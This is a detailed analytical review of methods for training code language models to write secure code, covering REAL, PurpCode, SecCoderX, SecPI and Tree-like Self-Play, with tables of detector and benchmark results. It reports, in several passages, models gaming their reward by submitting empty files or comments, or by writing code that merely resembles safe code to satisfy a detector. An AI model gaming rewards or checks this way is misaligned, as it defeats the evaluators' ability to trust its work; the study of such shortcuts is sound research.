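SafeCoder and ProSec assemble their security data before training starts. In reinforcement learning, a detector scores new programs throughout training, which gives the model many more chances to learn what the detector accepts. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote their own detector for the reward in REAL, the system they describe in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. PurpCode, by Liu and colleagues, uses CodeGuru as its detector. SecCoderX, by Wu and colleagues, replaces the analyzer with a language model trained to detect vulnerabilities.

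| System | Detector in the reward | Graders of the trained model | Any grader outside the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL | The team's own data-flow detector | The same detector | No |
| PurpCode | CodeGuru | CodeGuru, CodeQL, CWEval | Yes, the last two |
| SecCoderX | A trained language model | Bhatt and colleagues' detector, CWEval | Yes, both |

PurpCode's scores rose sharply when analyzers checked the code but barely rose on CWEval, which runs it. SecCoderX made smaller gains, but two of its three models also improved on CWEval.

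### REAL's reward and detector

REAL's reward for a program is

R = α · Q + (1 − α) · F

where Q is 1 if the detector reports nothing and 0 otherwise, and F is the share of unit tests the program passes. The team averages the two, which makes α 0.5. A program that doesn't run scores −1. In early experiments the reward covered quality alone, and the model learned to submit empty files or comments, the same shortcut that Liu and colleagues ran into with PurpCode.

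The detector covers 18 CWEs. It first rewrites the program so that every assignment creates a new variable, so it can distinguish an untrusted value from a later, cleaned version of the same value. Then it traces user input to dangerous operations, much as CodeQL does. It takes the order of statements into account but treats all calls to a function alike, which Yao and colleagues consider enough for short, self-contained programs. They wanted to catch as many flaws as possible, even if that meant more false alarms. They had tried CodeQL on their tasks and found it "unexpectedly ineffective".

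They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes on two sets of security tasks. SecCodePLT+ has 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks. (Dai and colleagues used the same name for a different extension of the same benchmark.) SafeSQL has 339 training tasks and 85 test tasks, all involving database queries open to SQL injection. The table shows the percentages for the 7-billion-parameter model under different rewards. "Clean" means the detector reported nothing.

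| Reward | SecCodePLT+: works | Clean | Both | SafeSQL: works | Clean | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.9 | 39.0 | 11.0 | 64.7 | 88.2 | 58.8 |
| Unit tests only | 78.0 | 34.8 | 28.7 | 87.1 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Detector only | 34.1 | 83.5 | 28.7 | 63.5 | 100 | 63.5 |
| Unit tests and detector (REAL) | 75.6 | 82.9 | 61.6 | 85.9 | 100 | 85.9 |

The reward needs both unit tests and the detector. With unit tests alone, the share of clean SafeSQL programs fell from 88.2% to 5.9%, so training a model only to pass functional tests can make its code much less secure. With the detector alone, the smallest model wrote clean programs for 93% of the SecCodePLT+ tasks, but only 7% of its programs worked.

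These results can't show transfer, because the detector that supplied the reward also graded the test programs, and the test tasks come from the same two collections as the training tasks. REAL may also have learned to avoid some of the detector's false alarms. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of each model on the benchmark's secure reference solutions. At all three model sizes, about 87–89% of these copies' SecCodePLT+ programs worked, but the detector passed only 51% of them. A likely reason is that the detector flags many of the reference solutions too. If so, part of REAL's lead over the fine-tuned models comes from avoiding safe code that the detector flags.

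### A transfer test in the opposite direction

In one ablation, Yao and colleagues unintentionally tested transfer. Both benchmarks come with safety tests, which run a program to check its security. They trained a version of each model with these tests in place of the detector, then graded it with the detector. REAL scored higher, so they concluded that the detector is the better reward, but only REAL had trained with the detector. Grading both versions with the safety tests as well would have made the comparison fair.

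The version trained on safety tests is still useful because the detector, which wasn't used to train it, serves as a held-out analyzer. The best baseline is the model trained on unit tests alone.

| Programs the detector passed, 7B model | Unit tests only | Unit and safety tests | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL, of 85 | 5 | 76 | 85 |
| SecCodePLT+, of 164 | 57 | 77 | 136 |

Training on safety tests achieved 89% of the improvement that training on the detector did on SafeSQL, but only 25% on SecCodePLT+, which covers 17 CWEs. SQL injection has one standard fix, the parameterized query, which satisfies both the tests and the detector. On SecCodePLT+, the safety tests may miss many of the flaws that the detector reports, or many of those reports may be false positives. How far secure coding transfers from one grader to another seems to depend heavily on the type of weakness.

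Changes in the code during training fit this explanation. The smallest model first pasted user input into its SafeSQL queries and confused "or" with "and". It then switched to parameterized queries but still got the logic wrong, and later got both right. At that last stage, it also wrote `float(input(...))` to convert a price to a number. The conversion adds no protection against injection in a parameterized query. The model may have learned to include it because the detector counts it as a sanitizer, or because a price should be a number.

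Yao and colleagues also tested SafeCoder, which wasn't trained with their detector. On SafeSQL, SafeCoder raised the 3-billion-parameter model's clean share from 45.9% to 87.1%. The number of programs that were both working and clean rose from 23 to 38 of 85, so broken code can't explain the whole gain. On SecCodePLT+, the clean share rose by 8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and didn't change for the 7-billion-parameter one. SafeCoder's training had included SQL injection, and both CodeQL and Yao and colleagues' detector trace input into queries, so overlapping rules could explain the SafeSQL result. SVEN, which trains only on hand-picked pairs, did about as well, so the gain may not come from CodeQL at all.

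A detector gives no useful reward when the code has nothing for it to find, as with the perfect Bandit scores that Sijwali and Saha reported for SecureCodeRL. In one version, only 3 of the 20 test programs were valid Python, and Bandit can't analyze code that doesn't parse, so the perfect score covers only those three. The tasks were competition problems, which seldom call for risky operations. In a larger run on similar problems, 96.3% of an untrained DeepSeek model's programs were clean. At that rate, a model would write 20 clean programs in a row almost half the time.

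### PurpCode's two stages

PurpCode starts by teaching the model explicit security rules. For each task, the base model writes eight answers from a prompt that includes safety guidelines and hints about the weaknesses the task is likely to provoke. Each answer includes a written safety analysis. The team keeps one answer that passes its checks, removes the hints from the prompt, and fine-tunes the model on that prompt and answer so that it learns to recall the rules unaided.

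The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 143,000 tasks. CodeGuru scores the 78,000 secure-coding tasks, unit tests score 46,000 ordinary coding tasks, and a language model judges the answers to malicious requests and general security questions. On the secure-coding tasks, CodeGuru reports only issues of at least medium severity, and code that doesn't work can still earn the full reward. The team also tried reinforcement learning without the first stage, but the base model's safety analyses were too poor for the reward to improve them.

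CodeGuru's rules shaped the training tasks as well as the reward. Violations of some rules, such as those on Amazon's cloud storage, are rare in public code. For these rules, Liu and colleagues gave a language model each rule's documentation and asked for code that breaks the rule in a way CodeGuru would detect. This added 2,485 programs and 16 rules to the data.

The hints contain both general habits and analyzer rules. The one on command injection warns against building commands from unsanitized user input, which is a general habit. Its bad and good examples are these two lines:

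```python
subprocess.run("ls -l", shell=True)
subprocess.run(["ls", "-l"])
```

No attacker can influence the first line, because the command is fixed. A model that learns from this pair learns to avoid `shell=True`, whether or not untrusted data is involved. The alert quoted in the same hint links to Bandit's documentation for that rule. CodeGuru seems to include some of Bandit's rules, so rescanning PurpCode's programs with Bandit would be a weak test of transfer.

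The team also told the model in the system prompt that static analyzers would check all the code in its answer, even code that could never run. The team used this warning in training and in its own tests, where the models compared with PurpCode got the same prompt.

### PurpCode's scores inside and outside CodeGuru

The table follows PurpCode-32B through its two stages, starting from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

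| Test | Grader | Base model | After rule learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues' tasks | CodeGuru | 64.8 | 68.5 | 80.8 |
| Red-team conversations | CodeGuru | 45.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 29.2 | 71.4 | 94.8 |
| CWEval, Python | Running the code, plus CodeQL | 40.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 |
| Harmless security-related requests answered | Language model | 84.4 | 62.5 | 92.7 |

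The red-team conversations are not independent of CodeGuru, even though five university teams wrote them to attack an earlier, smaller PurpCode model. The teams were trying to trigger the same checks that PurpCode trains on, with CodeGuru judging the code, so they had no reason to look for flaws that CodeGuru misses.

CodeLMSec is a better test because CodeQL had no part in the reward, although the team did use it to help label weaknesses in the programs behind the training tasks. The share of programs that CodeQL flagged fell from 70.8% to 5.2%, a relative drop of 93%. Learning CodeGuru's rules alone could produce this drop only if those rules covered at least 93% of CodeQL's findings on these tasks. Such a large overlap is possible, since Semgrep caught about 88% of the vulnerable programs that CodeQL caught in GPT-4o's code.

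Some of the improvement may also come from refusals. The first stage's instructions told the model to refuse if the user's own code contained a vulnerability, and in the second stage a refusal still received a reward of 0.8. After rule learning, the CodeLMSec score had risen by 42 points, but the model answered only 62.5% of harmless security-related requests. Reinforcement learning raised that share to 92.7% while the CodeLMSec score kept rising, so refusals are unlikely to explain the second stage's gain.

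The scores in other languages are some of the best evidence that PurpCode learned more than individual rules. Its security training used Python, but its clean rate under CodeGuru on Bhatt and colleagues' tasks rose in all seven other languages tested, including by 34.5 points in Java, 18.9 in JavaScript and about 10 in both C and C++. The rules for those languages can't have contributed directly to the model's reward. However, many of them probably describe the same mistakes as the Python rules, such as using a weak hash function. Also, nobody checked whether these programs worked.

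The gain is much smaller on CWEval, which requires working code. PurpCode-32B rose from 40.0% to 48.0%, and a 14-billion-parameter version rose from 48.0% to 52.0%. On a set of 25 tasks, the larger model's gain would be two programs and the smaller model's would be one. A test this small can't rule out a moderate improvement, but the results don't support one as large as the analyzers measured.

### Exploit tests by another team

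*SecPI* reports independent exploit tests of PurpCode-32B on BaxBench and on CWEval in all its languages, with five programs per task. It gives no score for PurpCode's base model, so the closest comparisons are two reasoning models from the same Qwen family with no security training. One of them, Qwen-32B-D, learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1.

| Model | CWEval: correct and secure | CWEval: secure share of correct programs | BaxBench: correct and secure | BaxBench: secure share of correct programs |
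|---|---|---|---|---|
| PurpCode-32B | 30.9 | 64.1 | 18.4 | 68.8 |
| Qwen-32B-D | 46.9 | 63.4 | 15.7 | 64.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 48.2 | 57.5 | 18.4 | 63.6 |

PurpCode's correct-and-secure rate on CWEval is much lower than the other two models', mainly because fewer of its programs work. Dividing the first column by the second suggests that about 48% of its programs worked, compared with 74% for Qwen-32B-D and 84% for QwQ-32B. PurpCode also scored lowest of the three on LiveCodeBench, a general coding test, with 26.3% against 53.2% and 59.4%. The share of its working programs that are secure is within a percentage point of Qwen-32B-D's on CWEval and 4 points higher on BaxBench.

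A related model without the security training writes about equally secure code when the code works, which is discouraging for PurpCode. But the training's effect depends on how much of the working code from PurpCode's own base model was secure. If that share was, say, 50%, the training helped a lot, and if it was 64%, it didn't help at all. Other teams' results don't supply this figure. Patir and colleagues tested the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without security training, and its code was correct and secure on 41.2% of CWEval and 3.8% of BaxBench. PurpCode is therefore behind a smaller model on one benchmark and well ahead of it on the other, but differences in test set-up could account for much of both gaps.

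The prompts also differed. *SecPI*'s test prompts contained only the task, whereas Liu and colleagues had always included the warning about analyzers. If PurpCode's secure coding depends on that warning, its users would need to include it too.

### SecCoderX's case against analyzers

Wu and colleagues give three reasons not to use an analyzer as the reward. First, an analyzer covers only a fixed set of weakness types and languages. Second, it is slow: they score 2,560 programs per training step, and a tool like CodeQL may have to run many rules on each. Third, many analyzers need a program that compiles, while coding tasks often ask for a single function.

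The last two are engineering problems, at least in Python. Liu and colleagues avoided the delay by packing many programs into one request, as if they were files in a single project. CodeGuru then checked thousands of them in under a minute. Limited coverage is the more serious objection, because a faster analyzer would still miss the same flaws.

SecCoderX's detector is Qwen3-8B, a small language model, trained in two steps on code that people had labelled as vulnerable or safe. In the first step, it learned to imitate GPT-4.1's written analyses of about 37,000 code samples in nine languages. GPT-4.1's prompt included the correct label and an instruction not to use it. In the second step, the detector analyzed code from another dataset and earned a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. The detector's prompt always names one CWE to check for but also asks about other flaws. Without the named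 CWE, the detector's average F1 score fell from 67.9 to 64.0.

The team also needed coding tasks likely to lead a model to make specific mistakes. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro real vulnerable functions, prompted it to describe projects that might contain such code, and turned these into 24,000 tasks covering 24 CWEs in five languages. Each task targets a known CWE, so the detector can check for that specific weakness.

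### How accurate the learned detector is

Wu and colleagues tested the detector on four datasets and report that its average F1 score beat those of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the analyzers they tried. But F1 is generous to a detector that flags too much. If half the samples are vulnerable, flagging everything scores 66.7, barely less than the detector's 67.9. The datasets seem to be split about evenly, since they largely pair each vulnerable program with a fixed version. On that assumption, the published precision and recall imply these rates:

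| Dataset | Vulnerable programs flagged | Safe programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 81% | 80% |
| SVEN | 84% | 61% |
| ProSec | 89% | 68% |
| R2Vul | 71% | 27% |

On PrimeVul, the detector flags safe programs about as often as vulnerable ones, so its verdicts carry almost no information. It does best on R2Vul, whose training portion was used in the second step of its training. As with code models, what the detector learned works well on one source of labels and much less well on others.

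The detector still seems to help as a reward. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average safety score over two benchmarks rose from 47.6 to 54.0 with the full reward, but only to 48.1 when the team removed the detector and kept the rest of the reward. Nearly all of the gain depended on the detector. The model writes ten programs for each task, and even a detector that rates the secure ones only slightly higher can push the model toward secure code over thousands of tasks.

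### A reward that discourages deletion

SecCoderX doesn't use functional tests. Instead, it compares each new program with the one the model wrote before training:

R = f + v + l + v · l · (1 + s)

Here f is 1 if the answer is formatted correctly, and v is 2 if the detector passes the program and 0 if it doesn't. The length score l is 1 if the new program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the old one, −0.5 if it is 30–50% shorter, and −2 otherwise. The similarity s, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the old program's structure the new one keeps.

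A secure repair of similar length with s = 0.8 receives a reward of 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6. Leaving the vulnerable program unchanged receives 2. An empty program that the detector passes receives 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3, so deleting the risky code no longer increases the reward.

But the formula also penalizes some good repairs. Replacing `eval` in a calculator can easily make a short program more than 50% longer. With s = 0.3, that repair scores 1 + 2 − 2 − 5.2 = −4.2, less than the 2 points for keeping `eval`, even if the detector judges both versions correctly. SecCoderX therefore favours small, local fixes, such as swapping one function for a safer one, while redesigns of insecure programs often score poorly.

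### SecCoderX under independent graders

Neither of the two security graders supplied any of the reward. The CWEval percentages imply 119 tasks, with one program per task.

| Model | Clean under Bhatt and colleagues' detector | Secure programs on CWEval, of 119 | Secure function on CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64.5 → 73.6 | 28 → 29 | 19.0 → 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 62.4 → 68.7 | 39 → 50 | 30.4 → 34.3 |
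| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.5 → 69.4 | 40 → 46 | 32.9 → 34.3 |

The last column is the average share of functional tests passed, counting insecure programs as zero.

Measured by Bhatt and colleagues' detector, SecCoderX achieved between two thirds and all of ProSec's gain, even though ProSec had almost certainly trained on that detector. SecCoderX's function score on these tasks stayed level or rose slightly, so its code is unlikely to look cleaner only because it is broken.

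Overlap could still explain part of the gain, since a learned detector can flag the same functions as a pattern rule. On the task where the untrained model had used `strcpy` to add a slash to a string, the trained model used `strncpy` to copy exactly the number of characters it had measured. This change satisfies a rule against `strcpy`, but it also removes the small risk of an overflow.

The CWEval results don't depend on such rules. The number of secure programs rose for both Qwen models, but by only one for CodeLlama-7B. SecCoderX's gains in the last column are small, but ProSec and SafeCoder both lowered the scores there for all three models. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models could already write secure code and that the reward brought out this ability. The results are consistent with that, but they are averages over many weakness types, so they don't show whether the models improved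 on types outside the 24 used in training.

### Wider coverage or a moved blind spot

A learned detector could in principle detect a missing authorization check. SecCoderX's detector also works on incomplete code, and its second training dataset alone covers 265 CWEs. On average it flagged 81% of vulnerable programs, while in GPT-4o's code CodeQL caught 34% and Semgrep 54%. These figures come from different samples, and the detector's recall is higher partly because it also flagged most of the safe code in three of its four test sets.

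SecCoderX used only part of this coverage to train its code model, on tasks involving 24 CWEs. The programs behind PurpCode's training tasks cover 90 CWEs, although only in Python. Analyzer-based training can therefore cover more weakness types than SecCoderX did, even if the analyzer misses many flaws of each type.

It is also harder to know what a learned detector misses. Developers can read Bandit's rules and see that none of them covers missing authorization, but a language model's written analysis may not be the real basis for its verdict. To show that training improved the detector, Wu and colleagues give the example of a TensorFlow function that can write outside its allotted memory. The trained detector correctly calls the function vulnerable, but its stated reason is that the function writes to memory before checking the batch number. In the code shown, the check comes first. The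 function doesn't seem to check whether the number is negative, and the analysis never mentions this. The detector's own training rewarded correct verdicts whatever the reasoning, so it put little pressure on the detector to find the actual flaw.

If the detector often reaches its verdicts this way, a code model could earn the reward by writing code that resembles safe code. The CWEval gains suggest that the Qwen models still benefited from the training. But those models come from the same developer as the detector and may share much of its training data, so the detector may well miss the same flaws that they do.

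## Training on one weakness family and testing on another

Two 2026 experiments trained models on some weakness types and tested them on others. Both found gains on the held-out types, whereas only one of SafeCoder's four models had noticeably improved on such types. One of the 2026 experiments includes controls that help explain where the gains come from. Neither trained on an analyzer's verdicts, so they can't show what a model learns from an analyzer.

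### Two benchmarks that attack the code

The first experiment, SecPI, used CWEval and BaxBench, which both run the generated programs.

CWEval, by Peng and colleagues, has 119 tasks covering 31 CWEs in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. In each task, the model writes one function from a description of what it should do. The standard prompt contains no hint about security, not even a variable name containing "safe". One set of tests checks the function on ordinary input, and another checks it against attacks. To detect out-of-bounds memory access, for example, the security test compiles the function with AddressSanitizer, which reports invalid memory accesses while a program runs. Each task also comes with a secure solution that passes every test and an insecure one that fails only the security tests. Together they show that the flaw is possible and can be avoided without breaking the function.

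Current models still fail many of these tasks. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* reports results for 32 models from seven developers. Among the developers' newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Almost every model failed on log injection, in which an attacker puts a line break into a message to forge a log entry.

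*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) has 392 tasks, each of which requires a whole web back end. The tasks combine 28 scenarios, such as a forum or a file search, with 14 frameworks in six languages. The tests and attacks reach each server through its web interface, so they work the same way in every framework. Some attacks also inspect stored data, for example by searching the server's database for badly protected passwords. Security experts wrote the attacks, which cover 13 CWEs, with an average of 3.3 per scenario. A successful attack proves that a program is insecure, but a program that withstands all of them may still have a flaw nobody tested for.

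### How SecPI trains a model to look for weaknesses

A reasoning model writes out its thinking, called a trace, before it answers. *SecPI* describes a way to fine-tune such models so that they consider security in every trace:

1. A language model searches a public collection of coding problems for those whose solutions could contain a weakness. The team ended up with 1,327 problems, all in Python.
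2. A stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, solves each problem. Its instructions are to list the CWEs that might apply, write working code, and then make sure the code contains none of them.
3. The target model learns to produce R1's trace and code from the problem alone, without those instructions.

The procedure has no step in which an analyzer or a test checks R1's code, so some of the training examples may be insecure.

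One CWEval task asks for a C function that returns a welcome message with the user's name, for display on a web page. The original QwQ 32B, an open-weight reasoning model, wrote code that inserted the name unchanged, so an attacker could choose a name containing a script that runs in the browser (cross-site scripting, CWE-79). Its reasoning trace contained nothing about web security. After SecPI training, the model first worked out the buffer size, then reread the task, noted that the message would appear on a web page, and escaped the five characters with special meaning in HTML.

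Across CWEval, QwQ 32B's correct-and-secure rate rose from 48.2% to 62.2%, and the secure share of correct programs rose from 57.5% to 87.5%. These figures imply that the share of working programs fell from about 84% to 71%, so some of the rise in the secure share may be due to programs breaking. On BaxBench, the correct-and-secure rate rose from 18.4% to 22.0%. The team had first trained the models on BaxBench's unusual format and counted only improvements beyond that.

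### From injection to memory safety and back

SecPI sorted related CWEs into two families by hand. The injection family has 27 CWEs, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting and path traversal. The memory-safety family has 15, including buffer overflows, integer overflows and excessive memory allocation. SecPI trained QwQ 32B on one family and tested it on CWEval tasks from the other. The training set included only problems whose CWEs all belonged to the training family.

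The published table gives these percentages, with the change from the untrained model in brackets:

| | Injection to memory safety | Memory safety to injection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-and-secure rate | 73.3 (+8.9) | 89.3 (+24.8) |
| Secure share of correct programs | 51.3 (+26.0) | 68.8 (+39.3) |

The table's labels can't be right. The correct-and-secure rate is the secure share multiplied by the share of programs that work, so it can't be higher than the secure share. But the table lists correct-and-secure rates of 73.3 and 89.3 next to secure shares of 51.3 and 68.8.

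Someone may have swapped the names of the two measures, or the table may be transposed, so that each row is a direction of transfer and each column a measure. The next table shows the scores before and after training under both readings, and the share of working programs they imply.

| Reading and direction | Correct-and-secure rate | Secure share of correct programs | Implied working share |
|---|---|---|---|
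| Measures swapped, injection to memory | 25.3 → 51.3 | 64.4 → 73.3 | 39 → 70 |
| Measures swapped, memory to injection | 29.5 → 68.8 | 64.5 → 89.3 | 46 → 77 |
| Table transposed, injection to memory | 64.4 → 73.3 | 64.5 → 89.3 | 100 → 82 |
| Table transposed, memory to injection | 25.3 → 51.3 | 29.5 → 68.8 | 86 → 75 |

The transposed reading is more plausible. If the measures were swapped, security training would have raised the share of working programs by about 30 points, but it lowered that share on the full benchmark. The abstract reports a gain of 9.9 points in correct and secure code when training on injection and testing on memory safety, which is much closer to the 8.9 points in the transposed reading than to the 26.0 points in the other. Under the transposed reading, the untrained model is also much safer on memory tasks than on injection tasks. This fits the finding in *Newer and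 Bigger, but Safer?* that CWEval's dedicated C memory tasks had the lowest vulnerability rate in all 32 models.

Both readings show gains in both directions, but the memory-safety gain may be measured on only a few tasks. CWEval has 11 tasks written specifically for memory flaws in C. If they make up most of the memory-safety test, the 8.9-point gain amounts to about one task.

The families are also not fully separate. The injection family includes improper input validation (CWE-20) and the use of potentially dangerous functions (CWE-676), both of which can cause memory errors in C. The team excluded problems by their CWE labels rather than by what R1 wrote about them, so a trace on an injection problem could still mention buffer overflows, if only to rule them out.

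The gain in the other direction is harder to explain as a principle learned from one family and applied to the other. All the training problems are in Python, where buffer overflows are rare, and the most common memory-safety CWE in the full dataset is excessive memory allocation (CWE-789), with 107 problems. Learning to limit how much memory a program requests shouldn't teach a model to escape a username, so the training probably taught something more general.

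A further experiment suggests that this was the search for weaknesses itself. The team also had R1 write traces from a prompt that named the correct CWEs for each problem. That prompt worked best for the untrained QwQ 32B, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that reminders work best when they name the right weakness. But QwQ 32B's code was much less secure after training on these traces than after training on traces in which R1 had to identify the CWEs itself. The team found that R1 treated the named CWEs as requirements and skipped the analysis, so the traces contained no search for QwQ 32B to imitate.

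### Tree-like Self-Play on 40 unseen types

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Your Mistakes*, tested another method, Tree-like Self-Play (TSP), on held-out vulnerability types, using models that don't write out their reasoning. They trained the models on C and C++ functions in which developers had fixed a vulnerability. A language model marked the points in each repaired function where someone could easily have introduced a flaw, such as a call that copies a string. On a sample, its marks agreed closely with those of security experts (Cohen's kappa of 0.86). A separate Python experiment used SafeCoder's data, part of which CodeQL had checked.

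At each marked point, the model being trained writes its own continuation of the function. TSP then applies the DPO loss, with the developers' version as the preferred program y⁺, the model's version as the rejected program y⁻, and the model from the previous round as p₀. Both versions share the code before the marked point, so its probability cancels and the loss depends only on the code that follows. That code is the whole rest of the function, so the model also learns from differences unrelated to security. TSP also doesn't check that the model's version is unsafe, so the loss still penalizes a version that copies the string safely.

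The training data covered 110 CWEs, and the test covered 40 others. The table shows the number of vulnerabilities found in each model's test programs. Plain self-play is a similar method without the marked points.

| Training | CodeLlama-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64 | 30 | 37 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on secure code | 50 | 58 | 56 |
| Plain self-play | 42 | 41 | 46 |
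| TSP | 34 | 26 | 32 |

With TSP, the number of programs with at least one vulnerability fell from 51 to 27 for CodeLlama-7B, from 26 to 21 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 29 to 27 for the 3B model. With about 150 test programs per model, the two smaller falls could easily be chance. Ordinary fine-tuning also lowered the number for CodeLlama-7B but nearly doubled it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

The grading is a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues considered it too complicated to compile so much C and C++ code, so they used a language model to count the vulnerabilities. They don't report how well its results matched human judgments. They also didn't test whether these programs worked, and only measured the models' performance on HumanEval, a general Python benchmark. A model that writes less code leaves fewer places to find flaws, which may partly explain the Qwen results. Ordinary fine-tuning raised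 Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's HumanEval score from 51.6% to 73.3%, so the fine-tuned model may have written more complete programs, with more places for a flaw.

The paper also describes its test set in two ways. One passage describes 150 samples from DiverseVul, the collection of repaired functions behind the training data, covering 40 CWEs absent from training. Another describes all 40 types in "CodeQL's standard benchmark", some of which could overlap with the training types. The first description fits better, since the 110 training types and 40 test types add up to the 150 CWEs in DiverseVul. The paper's test of transfer to Python, JavaScript, Go and Ruby may contain another mistake, because CodeLlama-7B's totals there (115 originally, 103 with plain self-play and 94 with TSP) are identical to its totals on C and C++.

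Chen and colleagues also compared TSP with plain self-play by weakness type. TSP did better on flaws visible in one place, such as unchecked return values, which fell from 12 to 0. It did worse on some flaws whose cause and effect are far apart. Cases of use after free, in which a program uses memory it has already released, rose from 3 to 7.

### New principles or existing knowledge

The models may have learned new security principles that also apply to the held-out weaknesses. Or they may already have known how to prevent those weaknesses, and training only made them use that knowledge (the *elicitation* explanation).

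SecPI's controls mostly support elicitation. In one, SecPI gave the untrained models the instructions R1 had received, which were to list possible CWEs and then check the code for them. These instructions contain no facts about any particular weakness.

| Model | Correct-and-secure rate: original | With the prompt | After SecPI | Secure share: original | With the prompt | After SecPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
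| QwQ 32B | 48.2 | 60.7 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| Qwen-32B-D | 46.9 | 48.1 | 54.1 | 63.4 | 75.7 | 85.2 |
| Qwen-14B-D | 29.6 | 32.9 | 37.1 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 75.4 |
| Llama-70B-D | 40.8 | 46.7 | 49.2 | 60.9 | 73.4 | 79.8 |

The prompt alone raised QwQ 32B's correct-and-secure rate by 12.5 points, compared with 14.0 for SecPI. It produced much less of SecPI's gain in that rate for Qwen-32B-D, but for all four models it produced at least half of the rise in the secure share.

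The team also trained QwQ 32B on practical coding problems that the language model had classified as unrelated to security. R1 again received the security instructions. The secure share rose by 25.9 points, compared with 30.0 points for the security-related problems. The classifier's instructions were to be "very conservative" about calling a problem security-related, so some of the supposedly unrelated problems probably did involve a weakness. Still, if training on problems like these helps almost as much, practice at searching for weaknesses would be enough to explain the results of the cross-family test, without a principle that links injection to memory safety. The kind of problem does matter, though, since with competition problems the secure share rose by only 7.5 points and the correct-and-secure rate fell slightly.

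In a third control, QwQ 32B generated its own training traces. Its correct-and-secure rate rose by 8.6 points without any traces from a stronger model. The speed of learning also fits elicitation, since 437 examples were enough to raise this rate by almost 10 points.

Elicitation doesn't explain the whole gain. R1's traces improved results more than QwQ 32B's own did, by 14.0 points compared with 8.6, perhaps because R1 has more security knowledge or searches more thoroughly. Security-related problems also raised the correct-and-secure rate more than the supposedly harmless ones did, by 14.0 points compared with 7.6.

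Tests of simpler reminders suggest that elicitation works better in models that reason before they answer. When Vero and colleagues added a general instruction to follow security best practices, three reasoning models wrote considerably more back ends that were both correct and secure, while the other models they tested didn't improve significantly. Peng and colleagues gave four models that don't reason first a one-sentence instruction to write secure code, and the changes in their correct-and-secure rates ranged from −2.7 to +3.9 points.

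Adding security knowledge to the prompt, without training the model, also helps. For each task, *RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) looks up guidelines and short code examples, drawing on vulnerabilities and fixes from SafeCoder's training data. On CWEval's Python, C and C++ tasks, the correct-and-secure rate rose from 36.8% to 43.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 52.8% to 65.4% for DeepSeek-V3.

The guidelines may have given the models new information or only prompted them to use what they had already learned. On another benchmark, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate was 51.2% without help, 60.7% with guidelines it had summarized itself, and 64.8% with guidelines summarized by GPT-4o. Much of the benefit therefore didn't require a better-informed model to summarize the guidelines, although the underlying fixes still came from outside Qwen.

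Elicitation probably explains most of SecPI's transfer to held-out vulnerability types. The cause of TSP's transfer is less clear, because Chen and colleagues didn't test how much a prompt alone would reduce the number of vulnerabilities.

### Implications for training with an analyzer

If models have to learn each principle from their training data, flaws the analyzer cannot detect will become rarer only if they resemble flaws it detects.

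If training mainly elicits knowledge the model already has, the analyzer's coverage matters less than that knowledge, and the benefit should grow as models learn more about security from their general training.

But analyzer training may be a poor way to elicit that knowledge. An alert names a weakness the analyzer has already found, and SecPI's results suggest that models learn less when they don't find the weakness themselves. SafeCoder's masked losses trained the model to write the fix but not to find the weakness, which may be one reason the training transferred so poorly.

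PurpCode's training examples include a safety analysis, but the model that wrote them had been given hints about likely weaknesses. This may help explain why 64.1% of PurpCode's working programs on CWEval were secure, compared with 85.2% for the SecPI-trained Qwen-32B-D, though the two models differ in many other ways.

Elicitation also makes it harder to attribute any transfer to the analyzer. A model that improves on a held-out weakness type after training with an analyzer may have learned little from the analyzer's verdicts. QwQ 32B improved on CWEval after training on problems chosen to be unrelated to security, so an analyzer-trained model might have improved just as much from training that only prompted it to think about security.

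## Fine-tuned models checked by human reviewers

Analyzers and exploit tests both miss flaws that a person might notice, so two 2026 studies had people check some of the code that hardened models wrote. The reviewers mostly agreed with the automatic graders, which is some evidence of the graders' accuracy. But neither study compares the reviewers' verdicts on code from before and after hardening, so the reviews don't show whether the reported gains are real.

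### Fine-tuning on 54 examples per language

Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, fine-tuned four models from early 2025: GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. They used ten scenarios, each a partly written web program with a gap for the model to fill. Each scenario targets one CWE, such as SQL injection, path traversal or missing authentication. They wrote several secure completions per scenario by hand and used CodeQL to confirm that the completions contained no weaknesses. This gave 54 training examples in each of Python, JavaScript, Java and Go. They trained a separate copy of each model for each language.

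The main test used the same ten scenarios as the training, so a model could do well by repeating a completion it had already seen. The table shows average results for the four models, which wrote ten programs per scenario before and after fine-tuning. The third column is calculated from the published percentage reductions.

| Language | Programs with a weakness, before | After | Functional tests passed, before | After |
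|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 69% | 14% | 92% | 90% |
| JavaScript | 87% | 42% | 95% | 85% |
| Java | 77% | 46% | 90% | 94% |
| Go | 51% | 7% | 86% | 71% |

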